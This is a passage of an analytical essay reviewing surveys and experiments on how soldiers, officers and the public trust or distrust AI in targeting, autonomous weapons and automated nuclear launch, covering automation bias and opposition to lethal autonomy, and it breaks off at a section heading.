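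The abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), states that "explainable AI" features reduced the aversion and made participants evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully. Shereshevsky goes further and says that more detailed information eliminated the gap between human and software advice. A commenter on Schneier's post adds that the second experiment's scenarios showed three pieces of source data behind a recommendation.

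This is encouraging if people used the data to judge whether each target was genuine. But details can also make a bad recommendation more persuasive, as Dzindolet's explanations and the radiologists' heatmaps did. An army that wants to use explanations to overcome aversion should therefore check that approval rises only for sound targets.

The same reader lists vengefulness towards the adversary, conservative politics and being male as traits that went with higher approval of strikes. Technological literacy was related to how confident people felt in their decisions. Vengefulness matters when applying the results to war, because someone who wants revenge may approve a strike whether a person or software recommends it, and an observer could mistake this for blind faith in the software.

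### Labels on a gunner's screen

Soldiers may also ignore a machine altogether. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each cadet played a gunner using a remote weapon to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. They watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger approached, carrying either a gun or something harmless, such as a phone or a camera. Their orders were to fire only if they positively identified hostile intent.

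Some clips had labels like those image-recognition software produces, with a box around each object and a word describing it. Some labels were correct and others were wrong. The remaining clips had no labels. Neither the presence nor the accuracy of the labels had a statistically significant effect on whether cadets made the right decision.

The cadets ignored the labels even though the task was not easy. In one series of clips, they made the right decision much less often when the stranger held a camera than when he held a rifle, so accurate labels could have prevented many mistakes. The study rules out an overwhelming influence from the labels, but it was small and its estimates were imprecise, so it could have missed a moderate one.

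Dobos and colleagues had warned the cadets that labels might be wrong, and they suggest this led some to disregard the labels entirely. The warning cannot be the whole explanation, because Skitka's students received a similar one in the flight simulator and still over-relied on their aid. A more likely reason for the difference is that checking was harder for the students, who had to look away from one task to read a gauge, while the cadets were already looking at the person they had to judge. Dobos and colleagues observe that people tend to trust what they see for themselves over second-hand information.

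The information a system shows its user may influence over-reliance more than the user's opinion of AI does. A gunner watching live video can compare the label with the object, but an analyst who receives only a name and a score must search through phone records or informants' reports to check them.

### What makes senior officers trust AI

Senior officers, rather than cadets, decide how armed forces use AI now. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) reports an experiment from October 2023 with officers attending the US Army and Naval War Colleges. He used a conjoint survey, which randomly varies the features of a described system to estimate how each feature changes people's answers. The survey described AI that helps leaders make strategic decisions, such as whether to use force abroad.

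Officers trusted AI more when its purpose was non-lethal, when it was more precise and when humans kept some control. They also weighed the harm to civilians and soldiers against the chance of success. International oversight increased their trust, and officers who wanted Congress to approve the use of AI trusted it more. Differences between ranks were limited. Lushenko argues that these results contradict claims that military personnel defer to machines uncritically.

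Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin draw a similar lesson from Lushenko's research, including an earlier study of US cadets with the philosopher Robert Sparrow. They describe the military personnel in some samples as trusting AI in theory but holding conservative views about how it should be used and overseen. Lushenko adds that a study of senior British officers by Miron and colleagues found largely the same influences on their attitudes.

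These studies measure attitudes, so officers who describe sensible conditions for trusting a system may not apply them when it gives them advice, just as the pilots in the simulated engine fire did not follow their own rule. Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably, which combines belief with reliance. His results suggest that the officers' answers also reflected other considerations. International oversight may lead to better testing, but it does not directly make software more accurate. Officers may have trusted a system under such oversight more because they considered its use more legitimate, or because they would be less exposed to blame.

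He also suggests that people may trust AI "by proxy", after watching how others interact with it. Commanders shape the habits of their units, so a junior officer may adopt a system because her superiors expect it. A survey that people answer alone would miss much of that pressure.

### The effect of haste

Soldiers who are careful in experiments may still be careless in war, because the experiments leave out most of the conditions that make operators over-rely on machines. Participants in the aircraft task were hurried but had no other tasks to do, and the cadets typically finished the survey in 12 minutes, too soon to become complacent. The design also excluded omission errors, because participants who received no advice had no chance to change their answer.

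*Black Box Warfare* mentions reports that many operators in Gaza approved Lavender's suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. At that speed, one analyst could go through 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Spending half an hour on each would take 18,500 hours, or more than nine years of full-time work. To check the whole list that thoroughly within a month, an army would need over a hundred full-time analysts. With fewer, it would have to spend less time on each name or shorten the list.

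The evidence on time pressure, including the experiment by Cao and colleagues, gives reason to expect soldiers to rely more on targeting systems when rushed. Another commenter on Schneier's post wonders whether the Israeli personnel behaved differently because they knew they were under scrutiny, which may have made them more careful. Many would have known about the controversy over Lavender. They also faced no consequences for rejecting a strike in a survey, while in a real operation they might have to explain to a commander why an enemy fighter got away.

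But war could also make people rely on machines less, as Dzindolet and colleagues expected. The Israeli results fit this, since aversion grew with the number of people at risk. Haste and danger usually come together in battle. Haste may increase people's reliance on machines while danger reduces it, but none of the military experiments varied both.

A short check is not always a sign of bias, because an analyst may approve targets quickly when the rules require it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin point out that if procedures require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the senior officers who wrote them. The US Army's guidance for the Patriot missile did this. According to RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a high threshold for how certain an accurate system must be before the army strikes would reduce the risk of killing civilians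 through mistaken identity, while a low one could make a campaign effectively indiscriminate. An analyst who applied a low threshold faithfully would approve many wrong targets without any false beliefs about the software.

Even careful review may not reduce total destruction. Shereshevsky compares a traditional process that finds 100 legitimate targets in a year with an AI system that produces 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year. If analysts approved 90% of the traditional targets and only half of the AI's, they would still approve about a hundred times as many strikes with the AI system. Armies have often left lawful targets alone because they could not attack them all, and Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany worry that AI will remove this restraint. The argument is theoretical, as Shereshevsky acknowledges, and does not depend on anyone trusting the machine too much.

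Armed forces could measure over-reliance directly during exercises by inserting recommendations they know to be wrong, varying the length of the queue, and recording how often reviewers catch the errors. They could also have some analysts reach their own judgement before seeing the software's. If reviewers caught most errors with ten targets a day but few with two hundred, workload would be the cause, and teaching them to be more sceptical of AI would probably do little good.

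## Whether opposition to autonomous weapons rests on doubts about reliability

With an autonomous weapon, no analyst can reject a bad target before the weapon fires. In most polls, more people oppose such weapons than support them, but people can oppose a weapon without expecting it to fail.

Some people think a machine should never decide to kill, however accurate it is. Some worry that nobody would be held responsible for a wrongful death. Pacifists may object to an autonomous weapon simply because it is a weapon.

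In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka separate objections that better technology could resolve from those it could not. The fear that a drone will mistake civilians for fighters is "contingent", because engineers might build a drone that rarely does so. The belief that a machine must not take a human life is "non-contingent", because greater accuracy would not affect it. Concern about responsibility could be either, depending on whether people want someone to be legally liable or think that justice requires a human to make the choice.

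People's reasons also matter for the legal debate. The Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war for situations that the treaties do not cover, refers to the "dictates of public conscience". Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons cite polls as evidence of this conscience. A widespread belief that machines must not decide to kill would support their argument even after the technology improved, while a belief that today's machines make too many mistakes would support it only until then.

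### What pollsters asked

In 2013 Charli Carpenter surveyed 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons through the polling company YouGov. She describes the results in openDemocracy's *How scared are people of “killer robots” and why does it matter?* Of those surveyed, 55 per cent opposed the weapons, 26 per cent were in favour and 18 per cent were unsure. Nearly 40 per cent of the whole sample were "strongly opposed". Half the participants read about robotic weapons in dry military language and half read about "lethal robots", but both groups gave almost the same answers, so alarming vocabulary was not creating the opposition.

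The polling company Ipsos has repeatedly surveyed opinion on autonomous weapons for Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban. It described weapons that would select and attack targets without human intervention, contrasted them with drones whose targets humans choose, and asked how people felt about the use of autonomous weapons in war. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* reports that 61 per cent of 18,795 people were opposed and 22 per cent in favour. Opposition was 60 per cent in China, 54 per cent in Britain and 52 per cent in the United States, but in India 50 per cent were in favour and 37 per cent against, and Israelis split evenly at 41 per cent.

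Human Rights Watch (2019) dates that poll to 2018. An earlier poll, in 2017, left out Colombia, Israel and the Netherlands, so any difference between the two worldwide averages could partly reflect the change in countries rather than a change in opinion. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka report that the next Ipsos results, published in February 2021, again showed about 61 per cent opposed.

Opinion seems to have moved little in those years. American opposition was 55 per cent in Carpenter's survey and 52 per cent in the Ipsos poll five years later, while support went from 26 to 24 per cent. The two pollsters worded their questions differently, so gaps of two or three points are too small to show a change. *Adopting AI* recorded a small fall in average American support between 2018 and 2020, which also gives no sign that people were getting used to the idea.

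None of these questions specified how accurate the weapons would be, so respondents could answer "strongly oppose" whether they expected perfect accuracy or constant errors. The questions also offered no alternative weapon, so a respondent who disliked all air strikes would count as an opponent of autonomy.

### The reasons people gave

Carpenter asked her participants to explain their answers in their own words. Among opponents, the most common theme was that machines cannot match human judgement of a situation. Many also mentioned accountability, empathy or the chance of error, and some simply called the idea terrifying. She had coded only about half of the answers when she published these results, so the ranking of themes was provisional.

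It is hard to say how many of these people doubted the machines' reliability, because a single answer could combine that doubt with a moral objection. One respondent, who had served in the armed forces, wrote that a machine has no remorse, and that a human could notice that supposed fighters were really a group of children, while a machine would not. The first remark is a moral objection, and the second is a prediction that the machine will misidentify its targets. A researcher who had to put this answer in a single category would record only one of the two.

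Opposition was highest among active-duty troops and also high among veterans, military families and people who were well educated or well informed. The troops Carpenter quotes spoke of humans as a moral check on military action. Supporters most often said the weapons would protect American soldiers, which is a reason to want a weapon even if it makes mistakes.

In a survey published in 2021, Ipsos offered opponents of autonomous weapons a list of reasons for their opposition. Sixty-six per cent agreed that the weapons would cross a moral line, 53 per cent that they would be unaccountable, and 42 per cent that they could suffer technical failures. Many people chose several reasons. If 61 per cent of all respondents were opposed, then about a quarter of the whole sample opposed the weapons and worried about technical failure.

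That quarter probably understates how many people doubt the weapons' reliability. "Technical failure" suggests a broken sensor or a crashed program, and someone who expects a working machine to confuse a farmer with a gunman might not choose it. But agreeing with a reason on a list takes little thought, so people may also tick a worry that had no part in their original answer. To find out which reasons matter, researchers have to change the facts people are given and see whether their preferences change too.

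In 2016, Michael Horowitz tested whether opposition to autonomous weapons depended on how useful they were. According to Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka's summary of his results, opposition weakened substantially when people read about situations in which the weapons were more militarily useful than the alternatives. Many opponents were therefore open to persuasion, but a weapon can be more useful for reasons other than accuracy, such as keeping soldiers out of danger.

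### What happened when people read the error rates

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka tested the effect of accuracy directly in June 2022, in an online survey experiment with 999 Americans. Participants read that a multinational force with a United Nations mandate was fighting the Islamist group Boko Haram in Nigeria and had found a suspected training camp in a village. The commander could attack with either a remote-controlled drone, whose target a human pilot would choose, or an autonomous drone, whose target a computer program would choose. Everyone read that a strike might kill civilians whom the drone had misidentified as targets.

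The researchers randomly varied what else people read. A control group read nothing further. Other groups read that data from earlier operations showed the same risk of misidentification for both drones, a slightly higher risk for the remote-controlled drone, or a much higher risk for the remote-controlled drone. Participants then said which drone the commander should use. Those who answered "neither" had to choose one anyway.

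Only 7 per cent of the control group preferred the autonomous drone. The researchers compared each group with the previous one using odds ratios. An odds ratio of 2 means that the odds of choosing the autonomous drone doubled. Starting from 7 per cent, the reported ratios imply roughly these shares:

| Stated risk of misidentifying civilians | Odds ratio against the row above | Share preferring the autonomous drone |
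|---|---|---|
| None stated | – | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | 2.0 | 13% |
| Slightly higher for the remote-controlled drone | 10.2 | 61% |
| Much higher for the remote-controlled drone | 1.2 (not statistically significant) | 66% |

A small advantage in accuracy turned a tiny minority into a majority. The doubling in the equal-risk group is less certain than the large jump that follows it, because the doubling was no longer statistically significant when the researchers weighted the sample to resemble the population or excluded people who could not recall the stated risk.

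The researchers also asked a separate sample of 300 Americans, who read the control version, to estimate the risks. Their average estimate of the risk of misidentification was about 55 per cent for the autonomous drone and 37 per cent for the remote-controlled one. This is direct evidence about belief, which the polls lack. It favours distrust over automation bias, because people who had never seen either drone at work expected the one without a human pilot to make more mistakes.

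It is unclear whether participants' estimates were miscalibrated. The researchers designed the scenario using data on American drone strikes, in which about one in eight people killed was a civilian, and both estimates look high by comparison. But the civilian share of deaths differs from the risk of misidentification, which the scenario had just warned participants about. The gap between the two estimates may also be reasonable, since Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka write that no existing technology can tell lawful from unlawful targets as well as humans can.

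### What a change of preference reveals

The jump to 61 per cent does not show that most people oppose autonomous weapons because they expect errors. A woman who buys her books from a local shop out of loyalty may switch to an online seller that offers them at half the price, even though price was not her reason for using the shop. In the same way, people may prefer a human pilot on moral grounds and still give up that preference to save civilians. The researchers acknowledge that their experiment does not show that expected errors are the only or the main cause of the aversion.

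The equal-risk group is a better test of why people preferred the human pilot. About 87 per cent of that group still chose the remote-controlled drone. If they had preferred the human pilot only because they expected him to make fewer mistakes, telling them that the risks were equal should have left them indifferent, and about half might have chosen each drone. In the survey of 300 people, those who thought the risks roughly equal also tended to prefer the human pilot.

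That survey also allows a rough check on how much the expected gap in accuracy matters. Each percentage point by which someone's estimates favoured the autonomous drone raised the odds of choosing it by 3.6 per cent. The average gap was 18 points against it, so closing the gap should multiply the odds by:

1.036¹⁸ ≈ 1.9

The experiment, which had different participants, found that stating that the risks were equal multiplied the odds by 2.0. Both estimates are imprecise and may agree closely only by chance, but they suggest that correcting the belief that autonomous drones make more mistakes would persuade only a small share of opponents. The machine would have to be better than the human to persuade most of them.

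A forced choice between two drones helps to explain why. When the drones are equally accurate, even a faint preference for human control settles the matter, because nothing weighs against it. When the autonomous drone is slightly safer, the same faint preference has to compete with civilian lives. Because the researchers assigned people to groups at random, the shares in the table give a rough picture of how strong these preferences are:

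- About 13 per cent chose the machine when it was merely as safe as the human.
- About another 48 per cent would choose it if it were slightly safer.
- About a third would keep the human pilot even if the machine were much safer.

The last group may include people with an absolute moral objection, but also people who did not believe the figures or who doubted that data from earlier operations would hold in a Nigerian village. Some had not taken in the figures at all. The experiment would record the same answer from someone who deeply distrusts the machine as from someone who trusts it but thinks using it is wrong.

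In the control group, most participants who chose the remote-controlled drone cited its accuracy. They wrote that a person could better tell civilians from insurgents, or that AI was not advanced enough. These explanations seem to conflict with the equal-risk result, but a person can have two reasons and mention only one. The scenario had also just mentioned the danger to civilians, which would bring accuracy to mind first. One participant attributed the human's reliability to conscience, saying that the autonomous drone was more likely to kill innocent people because a human can make "the moral choice not to fire".

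### Responsibility and human dignity

A fifth group in the experiment read that the risks were equal and that military officers would be held accountable if the strike unlawfully killed civilians. If a lack of accountability were a major reason for opposing autonomous weapons, this assurance should have increased support. It had no significant effect (odds ratio 1.2), and a repeat with a larger sample produced the same result.

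This test is weaker than it looks because, in the repeat, the assurance did not significantly change how hard participants thought it would be to hold somebody responsible, which was the belief it was meant to change. A stronger assurance, such as the name of an officer who would face trial, might have done more.

Other evidence from the study still suggests that responsibility did not decide people's choices. Only 8 of the 216 people in the control group mentioned it in their own words. In a further survey of 1,037 Americans, 57 per cent thought it would be harder to establish legal accountability for deaths caused by an autonomous drone, and 55 per cent thought the same of moral responsibility. But people who held these views were no less likely than others to choose the autonomous drone. People seem to recognise the problem when asked about it, which would explain why half of the opponents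 in the Ipsos survey selected it from a list.

To study dignity, the researchers recontacted 836 of the original participants a month later. They asked how far people agreed that even terrorists deserve to be treated with dignity and that only humans should be allowed to kill humans. They also described a prison that would use an autonomous machine for executions, and asked whether this would violate prisoners' dignity more seriously. People who scored higher on these questions were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone.

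The link was modest. It was not statistically significant after the researchers weighted the sample, or in the groups that had read that the autonomous drone was safer. Few people seemed to think in terms of dignity. Of the 1,037 people surveyed, 71 per cent saw no difference in dignity between being killed by one drone or the other.

That does not rule out moral objections, because 41 per cent in the same survey thought it less ethical for a computer program to kill someone than for a human pilot to do so. The researchers compared eight possible reasons for preferring one drone, including cost, legal accountability and whether leaders would resort to force too easily. Three predicted people's choices: how often the drone would misidentify targets, how likely it was to complete the mission, and how ethical it was for the drone to kill. This comparison involved only about 160 people, so it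 could easily have missed weaker influences, but it suggests that doubts about performance and moral objections contribute separately to opposition.

### The same test in four countries

Results from one scenario in one country might not hold in others. Americans may be unusually willing to accept new weapons, and people may approve of almost any means of killing terrorists. In *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, joined by Anja Dahlmann, therefore ran a preregistered experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They varied the stated risk of misidentifying targets and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state.

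*Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a summary from the Peace Research Center Prague, where several of the researchers work, reports that people in all four countries responded similarly to information about risk. The identity of the enemy made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall than the others.

This makes it less likely that the American result was an artefact of the Boko Haram scenario. Chinese respondents were more favourable at the outset than Germans but reacted to the risk of errors in much the same way, so the level of support can differ between countries even when sensitivity to errors is similar. *Public Opinion Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2021) describes a pattern that fits the difference in level. In a survey of 142 countries, 59 per cent of people in East Asia expected AI mostly to help society and 11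 per cent expected it mostly to do harm, against 49 and 26 per cent in Latin America and the Caribbean. But in 2018 Ipsos had found more support for autonomous weapons in Brazil than in China, so a favourable view of AI in general does not determine what people think of autonomous weapons.

### Six military uses in nine countries

A more recent survey put autonomous weapons beside other military uses of AI. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, report the answers of 9,000 people, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Ipsos carried out the survey online between 28 January and 2 March 2026. Respondents rated six uses from 1, "not at all appropriate", to 7, "completely appropriate". The first column of figures below gives each country equal weight:

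| Use of AI | Nine countries | Britain | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | 5.27 | 5.08 | 5.22 | 5.50 |
| Recommending safe evacuation routes | 5.15 | 4.94 | 5.15 | 5.47 |
| Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | 5.10 | 4.71 | 4.99 | 5.52 |
| Identifying possible targets for air strikes | 5.05 | 4.67 | 4.85 | 5.41 |
| Suggesting attack options during combat | 4.92 | 4.45 | 4.83 | 5.40 |
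| Detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention | 4.51 | 3.89 | 4.31 | 4.98 |

The last of the six uses is the only autonomous weapon, and it received the lowest average rating in Britain, the United States, China and the other six countries. But its rating fell below the midpoint of 4 only in Britain. People disliked autonomy combined with killing but objected little to autonomy itself, since they rated drones that jam communications almost as highly as software that recommends evacuation routes.

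Both explanations of opposition predict that people will object less to autonomous jamming than to autonomous killing. Someone who thinks that machines must not decide to kill does not object to a machine that jams a radio. Someone who expects machines to make mistakes may also accept machines for jamming, where a mistake does little harm, but not for killing, where a mistake is irreversible. The ratings alone cannot show which reason people had.

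The results look far more favourable than the earlier polls, but they do not show that the public has come to accept autonomous weapons. In 2018, 60 per cent of Chinese respondents opposed autonomous weapons. In 2026, the Chinese average for the autonomous system was 4.98 out of 7. Opinion may have changed in those eight years, but the question also changed. In 2018, Ipsos asked about weapons that select and attack "targets", whereas the 2026 question described a *defence* system that destroys *enemy units* on the *battlefield*. A respondent who took this description at face value would picture a machine that hits the right people in a place without civilians, so the wording removed much of the reason to worry about errors. Jungherr and colleagues note that an offensive weapon would probably have met more principled opposition.

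The averages also leave out the respondents who rated none of the six uses, about one in eight. In France, 28.5 per cent said they could not assess any of them. Respondents who gave no ratings tended to be more opposed to lethal autonomy in principle and to see fewer benefits in AI, so the published averages probably make the public look somewhat more accepting than it is.

### Why people who see AI as useful, or as dangerous, accept it in war

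Jungherr and colleagues wanted to know which attitudes go with support. They asked whether AI would benefit society, whether it would endanger society, whether lethal autonomous weapons were wrong in principle, and when countries should use military force. They then estimated how much the ratings of military AI rose or fell with each attitude while the others stayed the same. The figures below are points on the seven-point scale for an increase of one standard deviation, which is a typical difference between respondents:

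| Stronger belief that | Average rating of all six uses | Rating of the autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|
| AI benefits society | +0.63 | +0.74 |
| AI endangers society | +0.13 | +0.19 |
| Autonomous killing is wrong in principle | −0.02 | −0.17 |

Belief in AI's benefits was by far the best predictor of people's ratings. For the six uses together, willingness to use military force came next, at +0.23. Moral opposition to autonomous killing was unrelated to the overall rating, but people who held this view rated the autonomous weapon itself lower. Their objection evidently does not extend to software that analyses satellite images.

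The result shows that people judge military AI partly by their general opinion of AI, perhaps because they know so little about military systems. It does not show that expected performance is the main source of support, because none of the four questions about benefits measured how often people think AI gets things right. The questions were about whether AI would expand the economy, help governments to plan and manage crises, help political parties to communicate with voters, and help humanity to deal with threats to its existence. Someone could expect all these benefits and still expect AI to misidentify a truck.

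The positive link between perceived dangers and support was the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. They suggest that some people fear AI because they think it is powerful, and so conclude that their own country needs it while its rivals arm themselves. They also suggest that people who pay more attention to AI see both its promise and its dangers. The questions about dangers concerned unemployment, loss of control over people's lives, manipulation of voters and threats to humanity, but again not errors. An AI could manipulate voters without malfunctioning, so the result does not show that people support weapons they expect to malfunction.

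Another possible explanation is that some people tend to agree with statements and pick high numbers whatever the question. This habit would create a positive link between ratings of military AI and almost any other set of statements. Confidence in international rules also went with more support for military AI, although the researchers had predicted less. The survey company removed people who gave the same answer to everything too quickly, but some people with a milder habit could have remained. Because the links with perceived dangers and with confidence in international rules were small, this habit could explain much of both. It is unlikely to explain the much larger link with benefits.

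People's support for a general principle may be a poor guide to how they judge a particular case. American respondents gave an average of 6.05 out of 7 to the statement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, but they also rated the autonomous weapon at 4.31, slightly on the side of "appropriate". Perhaps some thought that a commander who switches on a defence system is in control of it. Others may hold the principle but make an exception when the people at risk are enemy soldiers.

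*Morally Opposed?*, a 2026 paper by Michael Horowitz and Sarah Maxey, offers a possible explanation for such exceptions. According to Jungherr and colleagues, it distinguishes opponents of autonomous weapons who have a moral conviction about removing humans from life-and-death decisions from those who object conditionally, depending on how effective the weapons are and what results they expect. Good test results would be expected to change the minds of conditional opponents but not moral ones. Jungherr and colleagues designed their questions about principle to find moral opponents, so a weak link with those answers does not show how many conditional opponents there were.

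The experiment with the two drones suggests that many people fall between these types. They prefer a human to make the decision even when accuracy is equal, as a moral opponent would, but accept a machine's decision if it would slightly reduce civilian deaths, as a conditional opponent would. Such a preference is still moral, but people rank it below the lives of bystanders.

### Support without trust

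People may oppose a use of AI for reasons other than distrust, and they may also support uses that they do not trust. Sarah Kreps, Paul Lushenko and colleagues proposed the name "trust paradox" for such support in 2023, based on a survey experiment in the United States.

A person can support an autonomous weapon without trusting it. Suppose a town faces attacks by small drones, and human gunners shoot down 40 in every 100. A voter thinks an autonomous defence system would shoot down 70. She would not trust a machine that misses almost a third of its targets, and might say so in a survey, but she would still support installing it because the gunners miss more. Another voter might expect no improvement but want the system because a hostile neighbour has one, or because he hopes later versions will be better.

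Zhang suggests that questions about AI's effects on society, or about support for developing it, could be measuring the public's general level of trust. The trust paradox is a reason to be careful about inferring trust from such answers. In the 2026 ratings, people in nine countries found many military uses of AI appropriate, but a high rating from someone like the first voter would not mean that she thinks the machine is reliable.

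In early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic were in a dispute because Anthropic wanted to restrict how the armed forces could use its AI models. Their public argument was partly about whether current models were reliable enough. The nine-country survey is of little use for judging the public's reaction, because respondents rated military AI in general and most of the survey period had passed before The New York Times reported on 1 March how the negotiations had broken down.

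A poll of which side Americans took would be hard to interpret. People could back Anthropic because they think its models make too many errors to control weapons, because they think no machine should control weapons, or because they dislike the administration. Others could share all of Anthropic's doubts about the models but back the Pentagon because they think elected governments, not companies, should decide how an army uses its tools. Pollsters would learn more by first asking how often people expect such a model to choose the wrong target, compared with a trained soldier, and then asking whether they would still want the restriction if the model made fewer mistakes than the soldier.

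## Whether people expect automated nuclear launch systems to fail

People who judge how often an automated nuclear arsenal would fire by mistake have to draw on Cold War history, films, the failures of other machines, or their opinion of the country that owns the arsenal.

### Dead Hand and the false alarm of 1983

Dead Hand, the nearest precedent, automated the steps before a launch but left the launch itself to an officer in a bunker. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, adds that, by most accounts, the system would first have notified the Soviet General Staff of an attack and waited for a response. If none came, it would also have fired communication rockets to transmit the launch order. Experts disagree about the details and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed the system. The American Emergency Action Message system also automated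 the delivery of a launch order, but only after a person had activated it.

Dead Hand reacted to explosions, not to warnings of incoming missiles. A false satellite warning should not have set it off, because ground sensors would have detected no blast.

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system, Oko, indicated that American missiles were on their way, but it had picked up light reflecting off clouds, according to Lawfare. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided that the computer was wrong and reported a malfunction instead of an attack. Schwartz and Horowitz think that a report of an attack could have led the Soviet leaders to retaliate at once. Nobody can be sure, because the leaders might also have doubted it.

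Petrov's story gives people a specific reason to fear an automated arsenal, because the machine was wrong and the man who could overrule it judged correctly. But the story is famous because he was right, and human judgement can also fail. The crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an airliner even though the data on their screens was accurate.

### Why analysts fear an officer who trusts the screen

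An automated launch system would leave nobody in Petrov's position. Horowitz warns that governments with complete trust in AI-based early warning might employ fewer watch officers, or none. Even if they kept the officers, analysts worry that automation bias could lead them to defer to the machine, much as pilots in a simulator shut down a healthy engine because of a false fire warning.

A very accurate warning system can still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose that a system detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one night in 1,000, and that the chance of an attack on an ordinary night is one in 100,000. When the alarm sounds:

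chance of a real attack = (0.99 × 0.00001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.01

An officer might reason that because the system is right on 999 nights out of 1,000, it is almost certainly right tonight. On these invented figures, he would be wrong 99 times in 100.

If engineers reduced false alarms to one night in 10,000, an alarm on an ordinary night would still be false about nine times in ten, but it would come only once in 27 years instead of once in less than three. An officer could serve a whole career without hearing one, and so get no practice in doubting the machine. Lyell and Coiera's review suggests that such a reliable machine would make the officer more complacent.

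Doubting an alarm is also harder to justify in a crisis. If the chance of an attack that night were one in 100, an alarm from the original system would be genuine about 91 per cent of the time. Petrov's scepticism was sensible on a quiet night but could be a terrible mistake during a war. The officer therefore needs a good estimate of how likely an attack is, which the warning system cannot provide.

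A computer's assessment of the likelihood of an attack may only reflect its users' fears. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to assess the risk of an American first strike. Its users fed it selective data that tended to confirm what they already believed about American aggression. According to a 1990 report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, this contributed to a scare in late 1983, when the Soviets raised the readiness of their nuclear forces during a NATO exercise.

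Checking would be even harder with little time and under great pressure. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI NC3 and Strategic Stability Risks and Opportunities* (2025) notes that some strategists doubt that promises to keep a human in the loop would hold in a fast-moving crisis, when people may rely too heavily on automated cues. *AI-nuclear integration*, a summary of an undergraduate thesis, reports evidence of automation bias from a survey experiment. In a simulated crisis, an AI system advised participants who were in a position like Petrov's. But survey participants know the crisis isn't real, so their answers are weak evidence of what an officer would do.

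Horowitz also gives reasons to think these fears are exaggerated. Militaries test their systems rigorously, dislike giving up control of their most destructive weapons, and can train early-warning crews to resist automation bias. Software that recognises a launch sooner could also give leaders more time to think, which might prevent a hasty response to a false warning. However, engineers would have to train such software on simulated attacks.

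He also applies the hype cycle of inflated expectations and disappointment to military technology, and considers the early period of overconfidence the most dangerous for nuclear stability. The distrust that follows can also do harm, because officers might ignore a good system that could have exposed a false warning. But he adds that slightly too much doubt about missile detection could be a useful safeguard against automation bias. Based on the figures above, a few seconds of unnecessary checking do far less harm than an accidental war.

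### The invasion of Estonia

To find out what ordinary citizens expect, Schwartz and Horowitz asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia invades Estonia in 2030. In the scenario, the war in Ukraine formally ended in 2025, and Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, which has a large nuclear arsenal. Britain must decide whether to join other NATO members in using missiles or strike aircraft against the Russian forces.

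In the first survey, in September 2023, 800 adults read that Putin had publicly warned NATO not to take either step, without mentioning nuclear weapons. After answering questions about this ambiguous threat, they read a second version of the story, in which Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign of such an attack. The researchers randomly gave each person one of two endings:

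- **Human control:** Putin would make the final decision.
- **Automation:** Russia's AI systems would launch automatically if its early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. A computer, "rather than Putin", would make the final decision.

In both endings, British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed that Putin had given the order. In the automated version, they had also confirmed that the system was switched on.

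This imaginary system needs only a report from the early-warning system to launch, whereas Dead Hand needed an explosion. If the Soviet Union had used such a system, Oko's false alarm would have fired the missiles directly.

Participants then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's red line, and the chance that it would use one by mistake if NATO did not. They also rated how much they supported crossing the line.

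A second survey, in February 2024, used milder wording with about 1,060 other members of the public. The researchers removed the sentences about who would make the final decision, because a real automated system might have an override and the stark contrast between Putin and a computer could have exaggerated the effect. In October 2024 they used the milder wording with 117 members of parliament (MPs), recruited through YouGov. Each MP read the ambiguous threat first, then both explicit ones in random order.

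| Effect of automation, compared with human control | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected chance of launch if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | 0.6 points higher (not significant) |
| Expected chance of launch by mistake | Over 13 points higher | Higher | 1.6 points higher (not significant) |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower | Lower (not significant) | 9 points lower |

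The published article gives the direction and statistical significance of the effects in the second public survey, but the figures are in its appendix. In an August 2026 summary for War on the Rocks, Schwartz and Horowitz say that automation raised the expected chance of a launch across the red line by over 13 points in a public sample of over 1,000. This may be the second survey's result. They call the changes in attitude "meaningful but modest".

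The results support their prediction about the public, and count against the idea that people widely believe computers do not make mistakes. The effect was fairly specific. In the first survey, people who read about the automated system did not see Russia as significantly more threatening overall, and did not show significantly more support for military spending or for keeping Britain's nuclear weapons. General alarm at the word "automated" therefore seems unlikely to explain the effect, although most people already felt so threatened that their ratings could not have risen much.

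The surveys did not measure whether people would want their own country to have an automated nuclear launch system. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of accidents may reduce public support for these systems. This is plausible but untested.

### Why fear of a mistake might make people back down

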